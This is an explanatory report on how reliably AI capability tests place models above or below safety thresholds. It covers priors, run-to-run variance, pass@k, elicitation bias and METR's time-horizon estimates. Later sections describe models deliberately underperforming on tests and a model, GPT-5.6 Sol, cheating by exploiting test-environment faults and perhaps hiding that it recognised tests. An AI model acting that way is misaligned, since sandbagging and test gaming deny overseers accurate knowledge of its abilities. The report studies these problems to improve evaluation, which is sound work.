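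Adding new tasks does not always make a score reliable, because the instructions around the tasks matter too. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives an extreme example. It examines probes, which are measurements taken from a model's internal activity, and finds that only 0.8 percent of the variance in the reported number is attributable to the model. The reliability coefficient was 0.018. It would rise to just 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited variations of the surrounding text. Ordinary test scores may behave differently, but the example shows why a developer needs to know which source of variation is large before paying for more tasks.

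The claim being tested determines which conditions should vary. If the wording of an instruction is arbitrary, an equivalent test can use another wording. Tools are different because they change what the model can do. If a model scores 48 without a search tool and 56 with one, the difference is not an inconsistency, because the scores describe two examinees. The second is the relevant one if users will have the tool. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a ratio to detect a related problem in research on AI preferences. A ratio near one means the result describes a model paired with a particular measuring instrument, not the model alone.

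A later checkpoint, a version of the model saved further into training, is also a different examinee. If an early checkpoint scores 44 and the final model scores 52, their average of 48 doesn't describe either one. The early score still gives the developer some idea of what to expect from the final model.

### What the developer knew before the test

The Φ formula gives the probability of a wrong verdict for a given true score. After a test, the developer knows the observed score and needs the probability that the model's true score is above the cut. Bayes' rule gives this probability by combining the test result with a prior, which describes what the developer believed before the test and how firmly.

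Suppose a model scores 48 percent with a standard error of 5 points, and the cut is 50. Earlier models lead the developer to expect a true score of about 45, with a standard deviation of 10. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, each source gets a weight in inverse proportion to its variance. The variances are 25 for the test and 100 for the prior, so the test gets 80 percent of the weight and the prior 20 percent:

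best estimate = 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 45 = 47.4

The remaining uncertainty is about 4.5 points, which gives a 28 percent chance that the true score is above the cut of 50. If the developer had expected 60 instead of 45, the same test score would give a best estimate of 50.4 and a 54 percent chance of being above the cut. The table also shows the results for a larger test with the same score (own arithmetic).

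| Expected true score before the test | Chance of being above 50 before the test | After a score of 48% on 100 tasks | After a score of 48% on 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation | – | 34% | 21% |
| 45%, standard deviation 10 | 31% | 28% | 18% |
| 60%, standard deviation 10 | 84% | 54% | 30% |

A larger test narrows the difference between the answers but doesn't eliminate it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) expresses the same dependence in odds, stating that a clean test result has to provide more evidence when the prior odds that a model is unsafe are higher. In the example, the prior odds of being above the cut are about 5.3 to 1 with an expected score of 60, and 0.45 to 1 with an expected score of 45. To reach the same final odds, the developer with the higher expected score needs evidence about twelve times as strong (own arithmetic).

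The regressed score in educational testing is the same calculation, with the group average as the prior. Brennan and Wan note that some aspects of it are contentious. A pupil can reasonably object to being marked down because the rest of the class is weak. This objection has little force for an AI model, since the test is meant to protect other people, but the developer still has to justify the prior.

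### Can capability trends supply the prior?

A developer has usually tested a new model's predecessors. These models are too similar to be a good random sample, but their similarity makes their scores useful for predicting the new model's score. Ignoring those scores also involves an assumption. The "no expectation" row in the table treats true scores of 10 and 45 as equally plausible before testing, which would be unreasonable if the previous model had scored 40.

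Training records may provide further evidence. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) argues that they can predict when a model will first meet a fixed standard of performance. The method selects warning rules using some training runs and tests them on others, allowing false alarms in at most 5 percent of runs where the ability never appears. It requires at least five such runs on each side of every split. Developers of the largest models train very few of them, so they would struggle to collect that many runs.

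The main argument against relying on trends is that progress can suddenly speed up. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that someone who relies heavily on past trends will notice the change late, even if their estimates were good until then. Errors can also accumulate. If past tests underestimated earlier models, the prior will be too low, and a new test with the same flaw will seem to confirm it.

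Another problem is that the developer can choose the prior. In the example, changing it moves the answer from 28 to 54 percent without any new test result, and the developer has a commercial interest in the lower figure. Fixing the prior before the test and publishing the answer under several priors would make this freedom harder to exploit. I think a trend that points above the cut is a good reason to test further, but a trend is a poor reason to clear a model that the test alone would not clear.

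### How testing can lag behind danger

Bova and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how far test results can fall behind the abilities they are meant to track. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and takes the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of a model's danger. Each level has a detection rate *k*, which is higher where testing is better. If the rate is constant, the probability that the tests have still not revealed a crossing once a model is *m* levels above the threshold is

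probability of a missed crossing = e^(−k × m)

Their published results correspond to detection rates of 0.5 and 2 (own arithmetic). At the lower rate, the chance of missing the crossing is just under 10 percent, and detection comes on average 1.5 levels late. At the higher rate, the average delay is half a level. If danger rises by one level with each new generation of models, one or two generations may pass at the lower rate before anyone notices the crossing.

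A crossing is much more likely to be missed if good testing stops just above the threshold. Bova and colleagues reduced the detection rate to 0.1 from level 6 upwards, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The chance of a miss rose from just under 10 percent to about 40 percent in the case with weaker testing, and from practically zero to about 10 percent in the other. In the weaker case, tests between levels 5 and 6 contribute 0.5 to the exponent in the formula and the four levels above add only 0.4, which gives e^(−0.9), or 41 percent (own arithmetic). When the threshold itself was in the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss exceeded 80 percent in both cases.

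In another simulation, competition between companies quickly reduces spending on new tests. The early tests continue to work for a while, so the estimates look good and even improve. Then the models become too capable for the tests to measure, and just past the threshold the estimates fall far behind the models' actual capabilities. A developer who draws a trend through these estimates will see an apparent slowdown in progress that is caused by the reduced testing.

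These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't measure any real testing programme. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, and concluded that detection rates would be hard to infer from them. Their model excludes false positives, so it can err only by underestimating danger, whereas a real test can also overestimate it. They recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current estimated level of ability and tests of more severe dangers. Testing only near that level lets the underestimate grow over time, and testing only at a distant threshold can leave evaluators unable to see how quickly models are approaching it.

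## How much does an AI model's score change when the test is run again?

When a developer repeats a test on the same model, with the same tasks and settings, the score usually changes. It typically moves by about one or two percentage points on tests with a few hundred tasks, and can move by five points on tests with a few dozen. Changes of this size can reverse the verdict on a model whose score is near the cut score.

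### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, and the software then picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same answer.

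Even at temperature 0, an AI model often gives different answers when the same prompt is run again. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the small difference can change which one the model picks. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which the AI company Thinking Machines attributes varying answers at temperature 0 mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers, which began to differ around the 103rd token. With software that calculates in the same way whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were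 identical.

A developer could use such software to get the same score every time, but the score would be no more accurate. It would repeat one of the many outcomes the model can produce. If chance has pushed a model's score down to 48, below a cut of 50, every rerun will also give 48.

Tests of computer skills usually let the model act as an agent, working through a task in steps with tools such as a search engine or a command line. Mustahsan and colleagues list further sources of variation in this setting, namely slow or overloaded services, time limits, rules for retrying after an error, and loose matching of answers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that computer configuration alone can change coding scores by several points. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding test, in six configurations. A summary, ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in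 Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), gives a 6-point difference in score between the configurations with the most and least resources. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented failures unrelated to the model. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they previously could not.

Repeating the test on the same computers will not reveal this kind of difference. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method. Its developers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose a resource level that does not affect the results. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. For a capability threshold, the configuration with ample resources is the relevant one, because someone misusing the model can rent a bigger computer.

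On a long task, a small early difference can change the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by Qwen3-32B to fix the same software problem at temperature 0. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, the model looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

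When an AI system answers the same question differently on two runs, the difference often starts in how it plans its searches. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) put 739 questions about product documentation to a working AI system ten times each. They compared every run of a question with every other, about 33,000 pairs in all (own arithmetic), and found that the two answers were not equivalent in 8,092 pairs. In 44 percent of those pairs, the runs first differed in how they searched, most often in the number of searches they started at once. In 18 percent, the search was the same and only the final text differed.

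### Ten runs of a coding test

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much all this changes a total score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check whether the model's changes work. They tested three models that anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, a version of it with further training in coding called DeepSWE-preview, and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two scaffolds, which are the programs that give a model its tools and pass the results back to it, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its makers suggest. They ran the full benchmark ten times in each of the twelve resulting settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

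Within a setting, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the setting's average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. It was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six comparisons and the same in the other two. This is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases the variation, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value (own arithmetic).

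Lowering the temperature can also lower the score. In the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at its suggested temperature of 1.0 and 20.4 percent at temperature 0. A developer who chose temperature 0 to get repeatable results would have understated this model's ability by 11 points, and the results would still have varied between runs. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures.

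Suppose the cut score had been 31 percent for the setting in which DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4 percent. The standard deviation there was 1.0 percentage point, so the average was 0.4 standard deviations above the cut. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single run would fall below the cut 34 percent of the time, and two runs would fall on opposite sides of it about 45 percent of the time (own arithmetic). The ten actual runs ranged from 28.8 to 32.4 percent, so a developer who ran the test only once could have placed the model on either side of the cut.

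The 45 percent figure is probably a little too high. This was the only one of the twelve settings whose scores failed a check for a bell-shaped distribution. Its lowest run was 2.6 standard deviations below the average and its highest only 1.0 above. With scores this lopsided, fewer than 34 percent of runs may fall below the cut. If 25 percent did, two runs would still land on opposite sides of the cut 38 percent of the time (own arithmetic).

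Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to tell two agents apart. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a researcher needs 9 runs of each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 36 runs of each to detect a difference of 1 point. Comparing one model with a fixed cut takes half as many runs, or 18 for a distance of 1 point, because the cut doesn't vary (own arithmetic). Those 18 runs would show only how well the model does on these particular 500 tasks.

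### One success in five attempts, or five out of five

An average score does not show whether a model solves the same tasks every time. Two other measures do. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If a model has solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

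pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *m*. The score for the whole test is the average over all tasks. Suppose a model solves a task in 3 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the runs, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 92 percent. No choice contains five successes, so pass^5 is 0 (own arithmetic).

The measures can differ widely for the same model. In the more elaborate scaffold, at its suggested temperature, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of tasks in a single attempt, but its pass@5 was 52.9 percent and its pass^5 only 15.5 percent. If the threshold were 50 percent, the model would be well below it on single attempts and above it on pass@5. Devstral-2, in the simpler scaffold, was more consistent, with 63.5 percent for a single attempt, 76.2 percent for pass@5 and 49.1 percent for pass^5. The system that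 Gupta and colleagues studied found the right page in 61.5 percent of single runs. Over ten runs, it found the page at least once for 69.4 percent of questions and every time for 50.9 percent.

Pass@k is usually the better measure of danger. A person who wants help with a weapon can ask again, and a model that breaks into a computer system one time in five is dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat. Pass^k suits tasks where every failure does harm, such as handling a company's refunds without supervision.

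Pass@k is a good measure of risk only if the misuser can recognise the attempt that worked and failed attempts do little to set them back. A successful break-in is easy to recognise, but a novice with five plausible laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. An attacker whose first attempt alerts the defenders may never get a fifth. In cases like these, the single-attempt score may be closer to the real risk.

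A developer who uses pass@k has to choose *k* and the cut score together, because a higher *k* can only raise the score. The choice of *k* should be based on the threat, such as how many times an attacker could realistically try, not on how many runs the budget allows.

### How consistent is a model on one task?

Mustahsan and colleagues used a statistic from psychology and medicine, the intraclass correlation or ICC, to describe how much of the variation is due to a model's inconsistency:

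ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

Between-task variance comes from differences in the model's success rate across tasks, and within-task variance comes from its inconsistency on the same task. The ICC is 1 if the model always solves some tasks and always fails the others, and 0 if it has the same chance of solving every task.

They ran each question from two tests, GAIA and FRAMES, up to 64 times. GAIA has 165 questions that call for reasoning and tool use, at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES requires a model to find and combine information from several documents, and they used 50 of its 824 questions. The table shows their results for two OpenAI models with web search. The last column gives the standard deviation of the total score between runs, calculated for this report from their variances.

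| Test | Model | Average score | ICC | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 3.8 points |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 3.2 points |
| GAIA level 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 2.7 points |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 2.7 points |
| GAIA level 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 4.1 points |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 6.0 points |
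| FRAMES (50 questions) | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 3.5 points |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 4.2 points |

For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, 70 percent of the variance came from differences between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues call single-run results on those questions essentially unreliable. They take GPT-5's much higher intraclass correlation (ICC) as a sign that its improvement is genuine, and they advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too.

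That advice is doubtful for threshold decisions. GPT-5's ICC on those questions is twice as high as GPT-4o's, yet its total score varies more between runs. The ICC only compares the variance between questions with the variance between runs, and GPT-4o has little of either because it fails nearly every question nearly every time. On FRAMES, GPT-5 has the lowest ICC of the eight models tested, largely because it does well on most of the questions, so its success rate differs less between them. The ICC thus has the same weakness as the reliability coefficients used for groups of people, except that it depends on the mix of tasks. A developer with a cut score needs the two variances themselves.

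Some of the within-task variance may come from the marking or the time limit rather than from the models. Another AI model, o4-mini, marked the answers, and nobody checked whether it marked them consistently. Attempts that took longer than two minutes counted as wrong.

### Why some reports find little variation

Other reports from 2026 describe the variation as small. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tested agents that act on images a user sends, for example by reading a product photo and filling a shopping cart. They ran all 258 scenarios three times, and the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 points for KIMI 2.6. The Jais Team (2026), in *Jais 3*, ran six Arabic-language models three times on each of its tests, and almost 90 percent of the results varied by less than 1 point.

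The figures for MM-ToolSandBox are consistent with those for SWE-bench Verified, where the standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points, but the researchers judge these similar numbers against different things. Ma and colleagues compare theirs with the gaps between groups of models whose success rates range from 12 to 49 percent, where a point or so makes little difference. Bjarnason and colleagues have in mind papers that claim an improvement of 2 or 3 points. The same variation is large for a model 1 point from its cut score.

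Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If scores follow a bell curve, a measured value of 1.21 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.6 to 7.6 points (own arithmetic). The results for KIMI 2.6 may reflect this imprecision. When an AI judge marked the same set of KIMI 2.6's attempts three times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.79 points. Complete repeats had a lower standard deviation, 0.70 points, even though they include the agent's inconsistency as well as the judge's.

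In *Jais 3*, run-to-run variation differs between tests mostly because the tests have different numbers of questions. The variance of a score between runs is the within-task variance divided by the number of tasks, so the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of that number. A test with 100 questions had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, and one model had 4.2. The largest tests, including one with about 14,000 exam questions, averaged 0.2 points or less. If a model were equally inconsistent on every question, going from 100 questions to 14,000 would reduce the standard deviation from 3.1 points to 0.26 (own arithmetic).

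Task length probably also matters. Each of the 100 questions requires a model to combine information from documents of about 100,000 tokens. A test of 180 culture questions had an average standard deviation of 1.3 points, and shortening it to 100 questions would raise that only to about 1.7 (own arithmetic). The remaining gap suggests that models are less consistent on the long documents, though two tests are weak evidence. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with length, because an early difference between runs can affect more of what follows, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. Long tasks are also expensive to write and run, so tests made of them tend to be small, which adds to the variation.

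How much a score varies also depends on the model. A task that a model solves with probability *q* adds *q* × (1 − *q*) to the within-task variance before averaging. This is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 and close to zero when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails, so scores vary most when the model has a roughly even chance of solving many of the tasks. The scaffold can change which tasks those are. At its suggested temperature, Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of 0.7 points in one scaffold and 1.4 in the other.

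Finally, studies differ in how they repeat a test. *Jais 3* changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, and its AI judges always took the most probable token. Ma and colleagues restarted the agent, its environment and the AI model that played the user.

### More tasks or more runs?

The formula from Mustahsan and colleagues given earlier divides the between-task variance by the number of tasks and the within-task variance by the total number of attempts, so extra runs reduce only the second part. The table shows the standard errors calculated for this report using a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10, which are close to GPT-5's values on the hardest GAIA questions.

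| Tasks | Runs of each | Attempts in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.9 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

With 100 tasks, the standard error never falls below 3.9 points, no matter how many times the developer repeats them. Adding a second set of 100 tasks reduces the error more than any number of extra runs. On the hardest level of GAIA, for example, GPT-5 made 1,664 attempts at the 26 questions, and the 95 percent interval for its score still ran from 28 to 60 percent.

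For DeepSWE-preview, the same calculation gives a single run a standard error of 2.1 points, about twice what the repeats alone suggest, because the 500 tasks are themselves a sample. The run-to-run standard deviation of 1.0 implies a within-task variance of about 0.05, which leaves about 0.165 between tasks. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error only to 1.8. Given an average of 31.4, someone who looked only at the scatter of the ten runs would be about 90 percent confident that the model is above a cut of 31. Accounting for the choice of tasks lowers that confidence to about 59 percent (own arithmetic, assuming the tasks are a random sample and no prior expectation).

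Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using every available task before repeating any. This advice assumes that the tasks already exist. If experts have to write them, let *w* be the cost of writing one task divided by the cost of running it once. A fixed budget then gives the smallest standard error with

K = √(w × within-task variance / between-task variance)

runs of each task (own derivation). If writing a task costs 100 times as much as running it, and the variances are 0.10 and 0.15, the best number is about 8. On the same budget, this gives a standard error about 17 percent lower than a larger set of tasks with one run each.

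Extra runs are also the right choice when a threshold concerns only the tasks being tested, such as breaking into five particular systems. The between-task term then drops out, and only the model's inconsistency across runs matters. Pass@k needs repeated runs whether or not the tasks are a sample.

Two runs are enough for a first estimate of both variances. The within-task variance is half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. If a model solves half of 100 tasks and its two runs disagree on 20, the within-task variance is 0.10. The total variance for a success rate of one half is 0.25, so the between-task variance is 0.15 (own arithmetic). This subtraction avoids a bias in the method of Mustahsan and colleagues, which calculates the between-task variance directly from the spread of the task averages. Chance widens that spread considerably when there are few runs, which probably explains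 most of the fall in GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest GAIA questions, from 0.43 after two runs to 0.30 after 64.

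## Which errors remain however often the test is repeated?

Repeating a test reduces chance error because lucky and unlucky scores cancel out in the average. An error that moves every score in the same direction does not cancel out. A clock that is five minutes slow is wrong by five minutes however often somebody looks at it. Statisticians call such a constant shift bias, and it combines with the standard error as follows:

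typical total error = √( standard error² + shift² )

With a shift of 10 points, the typical total error is 11.2 points on a test of 100 tasks and still 10.1 points on a test of 1,000 (own arithmetic).

### Consistent but wrong

Suppose a model would average 55 percent with good elicitation, which puts it above the cut score of 50. The developer gives it poor tools that lower its average by 10 points. Its true score under these conditions is 45, and every repetition of the test measures that score (own arithmetic).

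| | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Probability of a false negative | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Probability that two tests agree | 73% | 99.9% |

High decision consistency does not prove that a verdict is right. On the smaller test, a lucky score gives the right verdict about one time in six. Scores on the larger test almost never vary that much by chance, so repeating it gives the same wrong verdict nearly every time.

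Classification accuracy doesn't reveal the error either. It measures agreement with the true score of 45, so here it equals the false negative rate, which is 84 percent on the smaller test and over 99.9 percent on the larger.

The shift harms only some verdicts. With unlimited tasks, the test would misclassify models that average between 50 and 60 percent with good elicitation, but a model that averages 65 percent would still score 55 and get the right verdict. For a model that averages 45 percent, the shift reduces the probability of a false positive on 100 tasks from about 16 percent to 0.1 percent (own arithmetic).

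A developer who knew that the shift was 10 points could cancel it by lowering the cut score to 40. But developers rarely know how large the shift is, and it can differ between models because better tools help some models more than others.

### Weak elicitation

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example with a much larger shift. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. The fair comparison is between 5 and 71 percent, since extra attempts alone raise a score. If the cutoff were 50 percent, no number of repetitions in the first setup would have revealed the ability that the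 model showed with Naptime's scaffold.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show the least a model can do but not the most, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, where testers only have to bring out more of the model's ability than an attacker could. Testers may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. This reasoning could hold for amateurs, but it is less convincing for a state with its own experts, and it fails if an attacker steals the model. Testers can't make the same comparison for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no tester discovered.

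METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a practical way to limit the problem. METR first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs a separate, larger set of test tasks, because adjusting the setup on those tasks could artificially raise the score and replace one shift in the score with another. Afterward, it checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish its work.

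### A model that underperforms on purpose

Better tools will not help if a model holds back. If it does so on every test, its scores will be as consistent as if it had tried its best. Barnett and Thiergart discuss training the model on examples of good performance to make it show its full ability. They think this might work for known security flaws, where people can supply the examples, but not for abilities that go beyond what people can do.

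Testers can also look at how the model reached its answers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the measured abilities were not misleading. Relying on this evidence requires trusting the written reasoning in the first case and the company in the second.

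The evidence on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was harder to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found far fewer mentions of being tested from Sol than from its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautioned that Sol might be recognizing tests less often, or recognizing them without mentioning it, and more runs would not settle which. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in its own evaluation of Sol, which makes the first explanation harder to accept.

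### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not obtain a reliable measurement. This horizon is the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs.

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated results with them discarded and with them counted as successes. The last column below applies a hypothetical cutoff of 40 hours, roughly a working week.

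| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above, but very uncertain |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Above |

For any cutoff between about 11 and 270 hours, the verdict would depend on the scoring rule. Repeating the test under one rule would not reveal this. If the interval of 5 to 40 hours describes how estimates would vary across repeated tests, two tests under the standard rule would give the same verdict about 95 percent of the time at a cutoff of 40 hours (own arithmetic).

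None of the three rules for scoring attempts that involve cheating is clearly right. Counting such an attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success can overstate that ability, because getting the answer by a forbidden route does not show that the model can do the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and it assumes that the remaining attempts are typical.

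The best rule for scoring a model that exploits a fault in the test depends partly on which ability the threshold concerns. Exploiting a fault does not show that the model can do AI research, but it could be direct evidence that the model can break into computer systems.

METR considered none of its three results a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might reduce cheating. Changing the test in this way would be more useful here than repeating it unchanged.

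### Can a verdict be sound when the measurement is not?

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research. It believed that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress.

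Such a verdict can be sound if the other evidence puts the model far from the threshold and is free of errors that could hide a crossing. Undetected cheating on the other benchmarks would have raised Sol's scores, so if those scores still looked ordinary, such cheating is not a reason to doubt a verdict of "below". Weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance would have lowered the scores, so METR's conclusion is more exposed to those errors. The trend is weaker evidence because it could not have revealed a sudden jump.

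Later figures support the verdict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. By these estimates, which are the company's own, AI was a long way from doing all of OpenAI's research four months after METR's evaluation.

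METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report before publication. METR writes that this review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR's earlier verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had more room for error. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged it a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. At a cutoff of 40 hours (2,400 minutes), even the top of that range would have to be almost seven times as high to reverse the verdict (own arithmetic). Most choices of method change an estimate by much less than that, but the treatment of Sol's cheating changed Sol's estimate by a factor of at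 least 24.

### A test that stands only loosely for the threshold

Even a perfectly measured score can lead to the wrong verdict if the tasks differ too much from the ability that the threshold describes. Under METR's strictest rule, Sol had a 50% chance of succeeding at software tasks of about 11 hours. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

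In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. His OpenAI figure adjusts for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The task lengths based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, but they are projected from a general index of AI ability, not measured directly.

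Part of the gap also comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, while someone who knows the project may finish it up to ten times faster, according to Naam. Even that would not explain a factor of 33. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it, which suggests that part of the gap is real.

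METR has responded by changing its tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A developer who tested only coding would miss this weakness and might wrongly conclude that a model had reached a threshold for automated research.

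In biology too, a developer could reach opposite verdicts depending on which of two results it used to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 participants did actual laboratory work, AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a process with several stages. The trial used models from mid-2025 and cannot exclude a small effect.

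Barnett and Thiergart point out that stand-in tests may also underestimate a model's ability, because real settings may allow approaches the testers never considered.

### Errors in the analysis

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's success rate from the length of the task. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in this calculation. Its software had applied regularization, a penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length, so their horizons came out too long. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026).

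More runs of the same tasks would not have removed this error, because even a perfectly measured success rate on each task would have gone through the same faulty step in the calculation. With a threshold of 10 hours, a reduction of 20 percent would change the verdict for any estimate from 10 up to 12.5 hours (own arithmetic).

The shape of the curve still matters after the correction. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and without them it could fall more steeply. Curve fitting can also make a model look weaker. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59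 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours. With so few tasks of each length, some of that discrepancy may be chance.

Another shift can come from the task lengths. METR (2026) reduced the chance error by enlarging its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimated times for the rest. It suspects that most of the longest tasks are shorter than their listed times, and adding more tasks with the same problem would not help. The lengths also depend on how people's times are averaged. METR (2026) says that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very long times, would raise the averages by about 25 percent.

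### Reporting several analyses beside the standard error

The standard error does not measure how much a result depends on the method of analysis. The developer can check this by repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices. It should choose the main analysis before seeing the results, then change one choice at a time, and finally try plausible combinations of changes. For each version, it can report the estimate, its interval and the resulting verdict.

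METR's review contains enough results for Claude Opus 4.6 to illustrate this with a hypothetical cutoff of 8 hours. We calculated the second estimate from METR's figures.

| Analysis | Estimated time horizon | Verdict at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 11 h 59 min | Above |
| Equally steep curves for all models | about 8 h 20 min | Above |
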